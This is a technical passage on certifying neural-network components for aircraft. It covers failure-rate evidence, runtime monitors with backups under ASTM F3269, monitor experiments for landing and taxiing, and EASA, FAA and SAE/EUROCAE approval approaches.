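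Balduzzi and colleagues report the most serious failures only in the appendix. On two approaches of the second flight, the system locked on to something other than the runway and gave wrong guidance. The prototype was flying without the function that should reject unfamiliar images. They report that the later version easily recognises the image from the first of these approaches as unsuitable, but this does not show that it would recognise the next failure as easily.

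The table compares this evidence with the limits. The second row is for the same flights if every approach had gone well, and the third is for the hypothetical million images.

| Evidence | Failure rate per approach | Against minor (10⁻³) | Against major (10⁻⁵) | Against hazardous (10⁻⁷) | Against catastrophic (10⁻⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights as flown, two with wrong guidance | About 1 in 10 | 100 times too high | 10,000 times | 1 million times | 100 million times |
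| Eighteen approaches without a failure | Below 0.15 | 150 times | 15,000 times | 1.5 million times | 150 million times |
| A million images, or 1,850 approaches, without a failure | Below 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 times | 160 times | 16,000 times | 1.6 million times |
| 300,000 approaches without a failure | Below 10⁻⁵ | Met | Met | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Only the first row describes failures that happened, and they came from an unfinished prototype that its pilots were trying to confuse. The other rows show how little the tests could prove, not how bad the network is. Even a much better network, flown on the same eighteen approaches, could not have supported a stronger claim than the one in the second row.

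For a network that advises a pilot in daylight, a fleet of 100 aircraft could close the gap with less than a year of recording. For a network that steers an airliner, even the 300,000 approaches in the last row would leave a gap of a factor of 10,000. To close it, an independent check would have to miss no more than one in 10,000 of the network's wrong positions, including those caused by fog or glare that also affects the check.

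## Containing a machine-learning component's errors with monitors and backups

Designers can check a machine-learning component in flight with a *runtime monitor*, a separate function that switches to a backup when the component crosses a limit. In a landing system, a neural network might estimate the aircraft's position from camera images for the autopilot to use. The monitor compares each estimate with a position from another source, such as satellite navigation. If the two differ by more than a set distance, a switch disconnects the network, and a conventional autopilot breaks off the landing and climbs away, a manoeuvre called a *go-around*.

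Engineers can develop the monitor and the backup by the usual methods because subtracting two positions takes little code and conventional autopilots already fly go-arounds. Those methods don't work for the network. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the aim is to limit what the learned controller may do rather than to verify it fully.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the *Simplex architecture*, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 for upgrading control software safely while it is in use. In Simplex, a high-performance controller normally runs the system while a simpler, more trustworthy one stands by. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes Simplex, which switches completely to the backup, from designs that gradually correct the main controller's commands.

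### The ASTM standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known by its number F3269, turns this design into requirements. ASTM wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind but allows for its use on crewed ones. The standard surrounds the untrusted component with four trusted parts:

- An input manager checks incoming data for impossible or inconsistent values.
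- A safety monitor looks for misbehaviour by the component or the aircraft.
- A switch passes on the commands of whichever source the monitor selects.
- One or more recovery functions act as backups.

The designer sets an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner limit that triggers the backup. Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 6 metres of the centreline. It rolls at 5 metres per second with its nose 10 degrees off course, so it drifts sideways by almost 0.9 metres each second. If the monitor and switch need one second and the brakes another two and a half, the aircraft drifts about 2 metres before it stops. The inner limit must therefore be no more than 4 metres from the centreline.

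The designer must also work out in which situations a monitor can detect the component's errors and in which a backup can keep the aircraft safe. The system may operate only in situations that meet both conditions.

The untrusted component can be a person. Some US Air Force F-16s have a system that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns it once the flight path is clear. ASTM uses this type of system as an example and treats the pilot as the untrusted component, because a pilot may occasionally be disoriented or unconscious.

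### Calculating the combined failure rate

Let r be the rate at which the component fails dangerously, m the probability that the monitor misses such a failure, and b the probability that the backup fails when needed. If these are independent:

dangerous rate = r × [m + (1 − m) × b] ≈ r(m + b)

Take a component that fails once in 1,000 hours, with a monitor and a backup that each fail once in 10,000 times:

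10⁻³ × (10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴) = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This probability is twice the limit for a hazardous failure condition, which is within the accepted factor of three, but 200 times the limit for a catastrophic one. Even a perfect monitor would only halve the probability, because the backup would still fail as often as before.

The table shows the largest value of m + b that meets each limit.

| Component's failure rate per hour | Major (10⁻⁵) | Hazardous (10⁻⁷) | Catastrophic (10⁻⁹) |
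|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | No monitor needed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | No monitor needed | No monitor needed | 1 in 100 |

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that such a design prevents unexpected behavior in the learned component from affecting safety. The calculation supports only the weaker claim that the design reduces the effect by a factor that depends on the monitor and the backup.

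Engineers must also show that m is small. By the 3/T bound, showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires the monitor to catch all of about 30,000 independent component failures. If the component fails once in 1,000 hours, collecting that many failures takes 30 million flight hours, as long as testing the whole system against a limit of 10⁻⁷. With a better component it takes even longer, because failures are rarer.

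Testers can create failures artificially instead of waiting for them to occur, but the result is valid only if the artificial failures resemble real ones. Another option is a simple monitor that compares the component's output with the satellite position. If engineers know how accurate the satellite position is, they can calculate how large an error the monitor will reliably detect, whatever caused it.

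A monitor can also break without anyone noticing, because it seldom has to act. If engineers treat the network's wrong outputs as failures, the 2024 rule on latent failures limits the remaining risk after the monitor has broken to about 10⁻⁵ per hour. A network that fails once in 1,000 hours exceeds that limit by a factor of 100, however reliable the monitor is. Testing the monitor before every flight would avoid the problem, since the rule covers only failures that can stay hidden for longer than one flight.

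### Shared errors, late takeovers and false alarms

The formula holds only if the monitor's misses are unrelated to the component's failures. If both use the same camera, glare can make them fail together. If 1% of the component's failures come from glare that also blinds the monitor, the miss rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, and the dangerous rate rises from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The monitor needs a different source of information, such as satellite navigation or a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, because better software would not fix this problem.

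A backup can also work perfectly but take over too late. Suppose an airliner on approach descends at 3.7 metres per second. The monitor and switch take three seconds, and the aircraft sinks another 15 metres before it starts to climb. The go-around therefore uses about 26 metres of height, which the aircraft would normally lose in the last seven seconds before touchdown, so an error in those seconds comes too late for a go-around. If errors are equally likely throughout a 90-second approach, about 8% of them fall in those seconds. Not all of these would end in a crash, but if they did, b would be at least 0.08, and the dangerous rate in the example would be 8 × 10⁻⁵. The designer needs a second backup for those seconds, such as a radio-based landing system that can complete the landing.

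False alarms add a term that the formula leaves out. Each one hands over to the backup when the component was working, and the backup may then fail. If false alarms occur at rate f and the system cannot return to the component:

dangerous rate ≈ r(m + b) + f × b

With one false alarm every ten hours, the new term is 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, 50 times the rest of the sum. If the component fails only once in a million hours, this monitor would make the aircraft ten times more dangerous than having no monitor. If the backup is a go-around, a monitor that keeps rejecting good approaches also burns fuel. ASTM tells designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate but does not suggest a value.

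If the backup is a pilot, b has no known value. The FAA does not consider crew error quantifiable, yet its guidance on crew action can let a manufacturer assume that the pilot will respond correctly. That assumption sets b to zero, and the rate in the example is then 10⁻⁷ per hour. If pilots responded wrongly one time in 100, the rate would be about 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times higher.

The ASTM standard is not entirely consistent about whether a human backup counts as trusted. It requires every backup to be a trusted function supported by evidence, and it allows a human to be the backup. But in its ground-collision example, it treats a licensed pilot as untrusted, because a licence does not fully address the ways people fail.

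### Experiments with landing

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three monitors on a small neural network that finds the runway in an image. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within the region intended for approaches. The second measures properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges, and rejects values that were rare in training. The third compares the network's internal values with those it produced when its output was correct.

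The test used 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. Dario and colleagues counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, marked something else as a runway, or placed the runway too inaccurately. The percentages below are based on their results.

| Monitor | Wrong images caught | Correct images rejected | Share of accepted images that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
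| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and orientation | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Inside the network | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41% of the errors, so the network was hardly more reliable on the images that passed than on all images. Only the monitor inside the network was clearly better than chance, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

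The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first monitor, because it is supposed to reject images from outside the approach region even when the network gets them right. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their classification, and they judged each image separately. A monitor that followed a whole approach might do better. But a miss rate of about one half is still far above 1 in 10,000, and the researchers conclude that their monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

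The tests also included images altered with blur, fog, noise and extra brightness, each at three strengths. At the highest brightness, the network was wrong on 60% of images, and the image-property monitor caught every error only because it rejected every image. In light fog, that monitor and the one inside the network together missed about half of the errors. Under heavy noise, the monitor inside the network caught only 6% of errors. It relies on the network's own calculations, which the noise had also disturbed, so the network and its monitor failed from a shared cause.

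Valentin and colleagues adapted a check that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. Their network locates the four corners of the runway in the image, which gives eight coordinates. Software then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these coordinates, and uses the runway's known size to calculate where its corners should appear from there. If the calculated corners are too far from the ones the network located, the software rejects the network's prediction.

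In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible aircraft position fitted all four runway corners, so the check flagged the error. When the researchers introduced the same error into the predictions for their other test images, the check's results were clearly separate from those for the normal predictions. This is good evidence that the check can detect errors of that size and kind, but the researchers did not measure how many smaller errors it would miss.

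The check works without a second sensor, but position and orientation account for six of the eight numbers, leaving only two to reveal an inconsistency. If glare shifts all four corners in the same direction, they can still look like a real runway seen from a slightly different place. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check becomes weaker as the errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect fully correlated errors.

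### Experiments with taxiing and collision avoidance

Taxiing is easier to protect than landing because the aircraft can stop. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a simulated aircraft steered along a runway with a neural network that used camera images to estimate its heading and distance from the centreline. The researchers degraded the images, for example by darkening them, and the aircraft braked to a stop when the monitor detected a problem.

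They adjusted the monitor on 100 simulated runs and tested it on 900 others from the same range of conditions. False alarms were close to zero. In over 80% of the runs in which the aircraft braked, it would otherwise have failed, for example by leaving the runway. So up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary in hindsight, perhaps because some errors in the estimated position would have corrected themselves.

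These results are much better than those for landing, but 900 runs are too few to establish a very low miss rate. Even if every run had contained a dangerous error and the monitor had caught them all, the test would show only that m is below about 1 in 300. The test conditions also matched those used to adjust the monitor, and nobody can guarantee such a match in service.

Real images may also contain deliberate interference. *GUARDIAN* (2026) simulates an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second while an attacker makes small changes to what its sensors observe. Without protection, the changes could steer the aircraft out of its safe area. An attacker searches for inputs that cause errors, so a miss rate measured on random faults is a poor guide to the miss rate under attack.

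Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes how Collins Aerospace applied the first edition of the ASTM standard to taxiing, using several kinds of monitor. Collins Aerospace reports that it used a Boeing taxiing system and gave the learned component a simulated defect, and that the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This shows that the parts can work together, but a demonstration with a known defect does not measure how often the monitors would detect defects.

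Engineers can define danger in collision avoidance with a few numbers, such as distance and direction, which makes it easier to specify what a monitor should check. Cofer (2023) reports a mathematical analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away when another aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor could easily recognise that situation, though it would have to act before then to leave the backup enough time.

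In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed the requirement for a verified backup. Their version of Simplex checks during operation that the backup's commands are safe, so the backup can be a neural network too. They proved that the design prevents collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on how accurately the model describes the aircraft, and the command checker now has to be as trustworthy as a verified backup would have been.

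### How strict the monitor's requirement must be

If a manufacturer relies on a monitor to make a catastrophic failure rare enough, the monitor must meet a strict requirement, even if it only switches on a light. Suppose a landing network gives dangerously wrong guidance on one approach in 100,000, and the pilots always recover if a light warns them in time. The light may then fail to come on at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, by the same multiplication as for a false green gear light.

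An ordinary indicator lamp that burns out once in 1,000 hours would not be good enough. Even if the pilots test it before every one-hour flight, it will have burned out by landing on about one flight in 1,000, which is ten times the allowed rate. The same lamp would be acceptable for a function whose failure has only minor effects. The allowed failure probability of a warning therefore depends on the failure it warns about and how often that failure occurs.

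The FAA already applies this reasoning to stalls, in which a wing loses lift. Section 25.1309 covers a stall warning system if the manufacturer needs one to comply with the rules, but not how the aircraft naturally behaves in a stall.

The requirement also applies to errors in the monitor's design. Nagarajan and colleagues write that if the function needs development assurance level A, every part that keeps the learned component within bounds needs level A too. If the monitor were itself a neural network, nobody could assure it by the usual methods either.

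In return, the manufacturer has to meet the 71 level A objectives for a small program instead of a large network. ASTM also wants developers to be able to upgrade the learned component after certification with as little new approval work as possible. But if a retrained network fails ten times as often, the rate of dangerous failures also rises tenfold, even with the same monitor and backup. Each new version therefore needs enough testing to support the value of r used in the calculation. For a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, that means about 3,000 failure-free hours.

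## Getting a machine-learning component approved

After testing a neural network and adding a monitor and a backup, a manufacturer still has to persuade a regulator to accept the network. For conventional software, the manufacturer would show that it had met the DO-178C objectives for the software's assurance level. Some of those objectives are impossible to meet for a neural network, and the manufacturer can meet some others without learning anything about how safe the network is.

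### Which software checks fail

DO-178C requires developers to trace code back to requirements, but they cannot do this with a neural network's weights. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that a network's behaviour comes from its training data instead of written requirements, and that people cannot interpret the individual weights.

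A single test can give a neural network 100% structural coverage, because the network runs the same code on every input. When Daedalean's prototype mistook a river with two bridges for a runway, it ran the same multiplications it uses to find real runways, so a coverage tool would have found no untested code.

These problems affect only the learned part of the component, its weights. The program that carries out the multiplications is ordinary software, so DO-178C still applies to it, and the chips that run it are ordinary electronics, so DO-254 still applies to them. Regulators lack a way to check the weights. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on its machine-learning research, states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

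### Learning assurance step by step

EASA's substitute is *learning assurance*, a set of planned checks on the data, the training and the trained network. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning defines the aim as confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must also meet its requirements, perform well on new data and tolerate disturbances.

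**Intended function.** Developers identify everyone who will use the system and describe what each person does and what the system does. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* adds that they must describe situations outside the intended conditions. For the landing network, one such situation is a pilot flying into fog halfway down the approach.

**Operating conditions.** In EASA's terms, the *operational domain* describes the operating conditions for the whole system, and the *operational design domain* describes those for the machine-learning component in finer detail. Suppose the system is meant for runways 30 metres wide at distances from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles. If the camera has about 33 pixels per degree, the runway will appear about 15 pixels wide at 2 nautical miles and about 100 at 0.3. The component's domain must therefore include every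 width in that range, as well as factors such as brightness and blur.

**Data.** Developers use that domain to set requirements for the images, including how complete and accurate the set must be and how correctly people must mark the runway in each image. Marking errors distort test results. If people marked the runway wrongly in one test image in 1,000, a perfect network would appear to fail on one in 1,000. If they made the same mistake throughout the training and test images, the network could learn it and the test would count its wrong answers as right. Developers also keep separate images for training, choosing between versions and final testing, and record which data they used for each version.

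**Training** takes place on the ground, and the weights stay fixed once the network is in service. Developers must identify the computers and software they used. If they want to argue that the training process reliably produces a safe network, they must also qualify those tools, which means proving they can be trusted. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers that developers rely on checking the finished network instead.

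To verify the trained network, developers choose performance measures, test it on independent data, and use the generalisation bounds described earlier to calculate how much worse it could perform on new images. They also test how it responds to noise and unusual conditions. EASA wants them to be able to explain the network's behaviour to engineers and investigators, and its output to pilots. If they cannot explain enough, they must reduce the remaining risk another way, such as with a runtime monitor.

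An aircraft's computer is usually much less powerful than the ones used for training, so developers often store the network's weights with less precision. If weights between −1 and 1 have to fit into 256 evenly spaced values, rounding changes each by up to 0.004. Each change is small, but an answer depends on millions of weights, so developers must show on the integrated system that the conversion has not made the network worse. If they later change the computer, they must work out which checks to repeat.

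The system records data in service so that the manufacturer can watch for declining performance and investigators can reconstruct an accident. Even a network that never changes can perform worse if the conditions it operates in change, for instance when airports install a new kind of runway lighting.

These steps tell developers what to show but mostly not how. The Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project, mentioned earlier, looked for methods. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a notice of the project's final report, lists three problems that Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis worked on: whether data are representative, whether a network's performance carries over to new data, and whether models and training methods are robust. The three organizations reviewed existing research, assessed methods and tools on complex aviation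 examples, and proposed a practical sequence for carrying out EASA's process.

MLEAP gave developers some tools and a procedure, but not everything they need at the strictest levels. EASA used the project's first findings in Issue 02, which still lacks accepted ways to meet several of the hardest objectives for the most critical components.

### Assurance level and the human's role

EASA adjusts its demands on two separate scales. The development assurance level, from A to E, depends on the harm an error could do. The AI level, from 1 to 3, depends on how much authority the system has:

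- At Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes every decision and carries out every action.
- At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time.
- At Level 3, the system has full authority. A person may monitor it remotely (3A) or take no part (3B).

EASA has since added a Level 0 for systems that process information without any link to a decision. The table shows why the two scales must be kept separate. The landing examples use the severity classes from Daedalean's assessment, and the other examples are illustrative.

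| What the network does | AI level | Worst effect of a wrong output | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot | 1 | Minor | D |
| Advises the pilot during a landing in clear daylight | 1 | Major | C |
| Steers the landing while a pilot can override it | 2 | Catastrophic | A |
| Steers the landing with no pilot | 3 | Catastrophic | A |
| Controls the cabin temperature unsupervised | 3 | Minor | D |

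A higher assurance level requires more rigorous evidence that the network works, while the AI level mainly affects what people need from the system. At Level 1, the pilot needs to understand a recommendation well enough to reject a bad one. At Level 2, the pilot also needs to notice a wrong action and have time to override it. At Level 3, regulators have to decide who is accountable when nobody on the flight made the decision.

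A pilot's presence does not automatically make a failure less severe, as the MCAS accidents showed. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and that people may trust a system too much or too little.

### EASA's cap on machine learning

Issue 02 limits the use of supervised learning, in which networks are trained on examples with known answers. At first, EASA will accept only applications whose machine-learning components "do not include IDAL A or B" items. An IDAL, or item development assurance level, is assigned to a single piece of software or hardware. A level C network may therefore advise a pilot whose checks keep the effect of a wrong output from being worse than major, but a network that needs level A because it steers the aircraft on its own is excluded.

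The cap is stricter for *unsupervised learning*, where EASA will initially accept only level D. In this kind of learning, a program looks for patterns in data without being given the answers. EASA explains these limits by saying that nobody has much experience of the guidance in operation and that some of the expected ways to meet the hardest objectives do not exist yet.

It is less clear whether a designer could get around the cap by adding other parts. Under ARP4754, if one part is at level A, another part independent of it can be at level C, even if the failure condition is catastrophic. A level C landing network might then qualify if a level A monitor and backup could prevent any crash it would cause. But EASA also rules out any "assurance level reduction" for items within a machine-learning component. Read literally, this stops a developer from splitting the component into two networks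 and giving each a lower level, but it does not obviously prevent the aircraft's designers from assigning level C to the whole component.

Bezzecchi and colleagues read it more broadly, giving a machine-learning component no credit for being only part of a larger system. If EASA agreed, even a very good monitor could not bring a landing network under the cap, so a manufacturer would need to settle the question with EASA before choosing a design.

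### From guidance to European rules

EASA applies the Concept Paper to individual projects through special conditions, which add requirements for features that existing rules do not cover. The paper itself is not law. The table gives the status of the main documents in autumn 2026.

| Document | Date | Status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Published guidance | Supervised learning and some unsupervised learning, at Levels 1 and 2 |
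| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposal, opened for three months of comments | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft, comments due by 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 |
| Second proposed amendment | Planned for 2026 | Announced | Applies the general specifications to each area of aviation |

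*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error, with rewards for good results. *Symbolic AI* draws conclusions from stated rules and facts. EASA (2026) describes Proposed Issue 03 as the last Concept Paper planned under its current roadmap. Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to operations with no human user present.

NPA 2025-07 is the start of the binding framework. EASA wrote it to bring into aviation the requirements for high-risk AI systems in the European Union's AI Act, a general law in force since August 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, EASA plans to write general specifications and then adapt the regulations for airworthiness, flight operations, air traffic control and other areas. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would begin this adaptation. EASA did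 not include that proposal among the recent documents it listed for the regulators' conference in September 2026.

The terms of reference base the rules on Issue 02, which covers nothing above Level 2. Bailey's report for the trade magazine AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, describes the first proposal as preparation for AI assistance and human-AI teaming. EASA's draft guidance therefore covers landing without a pilot, but the rules it is preparing do not yet.

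### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA began formal work on machine learning a few years after EASA. Unlike EASA, it wants to learn from individual projects before it writes general guidance. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours existing certification methods wherever they work and plans to start with uses in which an error would do little harm. It will consider "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed, before "learning" systems, which keep changing in service.

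A manufacturer with a novel design works with the FAA on an *issue paper*, which records how the manufacturer will show compliance for that project. The best-documented example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot decides whether to follow. Collins replaced a demanding calculation with a small neural network. The function is at level D, the level for minor failure conditions.

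Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how this evidence could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that manufacturers can certify machine learning under existing processes. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because an approved issue paper is an agreement about the evidence, not approval of a finished product.

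The example is also unusually easy. The original calculation can presumably supply the right answer for any input, so a computer could check the machine-learning replacement against it on millions of cases without a flight. No such calculation exists for a camera image of a runway. Success with the altitude function would therefore show that the approval procedure works, but provide little evidence about whether camera networks are safe.

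For other networks, the FAA has told manufacturers it expects them to state how closely the network matches its training data, how large they estimate its errors will be on new data, and how confident they are in that estimate. They should also show how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, whether the data cover all valid inputs, and what the network does with inputs outside its intended conditions.

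The FAA is also paying for research on the strictest level. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), Paul, Prince and colleagues study an imaginary system that uses three cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. They assume level A whether or not a human can override the system. They base their approach on three *Overarching Properties*: the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs (intent), the system behaves as specified (correctness), and anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm (innocuity).

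The advantage of this approach is that developers argue directly that the result is safe instead of completing a fixed list of tasks. They also have to connect facts about the network, such as its accuracy and training data, to dangers for the whole aircraft. But each argument is only as strong as the evidence for its premises. If one premise is that the network will stay within its error limit, developers still have to show how often it won't. Paul and colleagues say the method needs further work before people can use it across different levels of severity. Their report is not FAA policy.

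### The joint industry standard

EASA and the FAA could both accept a common standard, as they do with DO-178C. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE has been working on one since 2019, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

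The first edition will cover only components up to level C that are trained on the ground by supervised learning and keep fixed weights in service. Manufacturers cannot use it for components that their safety assessment puts at level A or B, the two strictest levels. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee, which includes the regulators, could not agree on guidance for those two levels. The level C limit matches EASA's cap for aircraft. The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors. The committee plans to add reinforcement learning and other methods in a second edition.

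The regulators still have reservations. EASA worries that the standard will come too late for its rulemaking and wants it to keep covering air traffic systems as well as aircraft. The FAA thinks the draft puts too much weight on how developers work and too little on the network they produce. If the two regulators asked for different evidence, manufacturers would have to prepare some of it twice.

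The FAA's objection is reasonable, because a team could follow every step carefully and still train a bad network. But measurements of the finished network are reliable only if the process was sound. If someone had accidentally trained the network on the test images, its excellent score wouldn't show how well it performs on new images, and only the records of how the team handled its data would reveal the mistake.

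### Approved and pending uses

Among publicly known projects, the altitude function has progressed furthest, with an agreed way to show compliance at level D. In Europe, several manufacturers have applied for approval of machine-learning systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but did not name the products or their severity classes. In September 2026, EASA still described assistance for aircrew as something industry was exploring, and gave no example of an approved airborne system.

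EASA has also tried out its machine-learning guidance on Daedalean's landing guidance, a Boeing taxiing system and a function that suggests radio frequencies to pilots. These trials demonstrated EASA's guidance and did not approve the systems. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, also list the detection of other aircraft in camera images as a use under study. Landing guidance has the clearest severity class of these uses. A failure is classed as major if the system advises the pilot in daylight and catastrophic if it steers the aircraft.

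### Can careful development replace a failure rate?

Regulators already accept software for which nobody has measured a failure rate near 10⁻⁹, so supporters of learning assurance can reasonably ask why a network should meet a harder test. Learning assurance even requires some things DO-178C does not, such as a numerical estimate of performance on new data. An industry expert quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* sees no need to "reinvent assurance" and wants engineers to judge each function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a network.

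However, Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful development is mainly evidence that a program contains no dangerous error at all, and only weak evidence of how often an imperfect program will fail. This helps with ordinary software, because a team can hope to write a flawless program that subtracts one position from another. But nobody expects a network that interprets camera images to be right every time, so developers of networks usually have to claim a low failure rate instead, which careful development hardly supports.

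The joint committee's slides treat a network on the aircraft as software that is either correct or incorrect, but they also equate safety in machine learning with performance above a threshold and an accepted level of error. If the requirement is to be right on 99% of images, a network can be wrong on thousands of them and still count as correct. Developers then have to use measurements to determine statistically whether the network meets the requirement.

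Learning assurance also lacks a track record comparable to DO-178C's. Conventional software developed to earlier editions of that standard has flown for decades, and on Downer's argument, such experience is the main reason to trust new designs. The earlier formula for a development method's track record gives a method with no completed projects only a 50% chance of success.

Manufacturers can build a record only if regulators approve some networks first, which is a good reason to begin with minor failure conditions. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each used the altitude function for 3,000 hours a year. One year without a wrong recommendation would support a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour for that network. The result would not transfer to a landing network, which has different inputs and a different task. The year would count as one success for the development method, but only if the recommendations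 were recorded, because a pilot who ignores a poor one may never report it.

EASA's cap is also sensible for a reason that EASA does not give. At levels C and D, a manufacturer could show both careful development and a measured failure rate, because recording approaches in normal service could test a landing network against the major limit in less than a year. At level B, such a test would take decades. A regulator who accepted a network at that level would have to trust the development process for almost all of the remaining factor of 100, before there was evidence from any network of how far that trust is justified.
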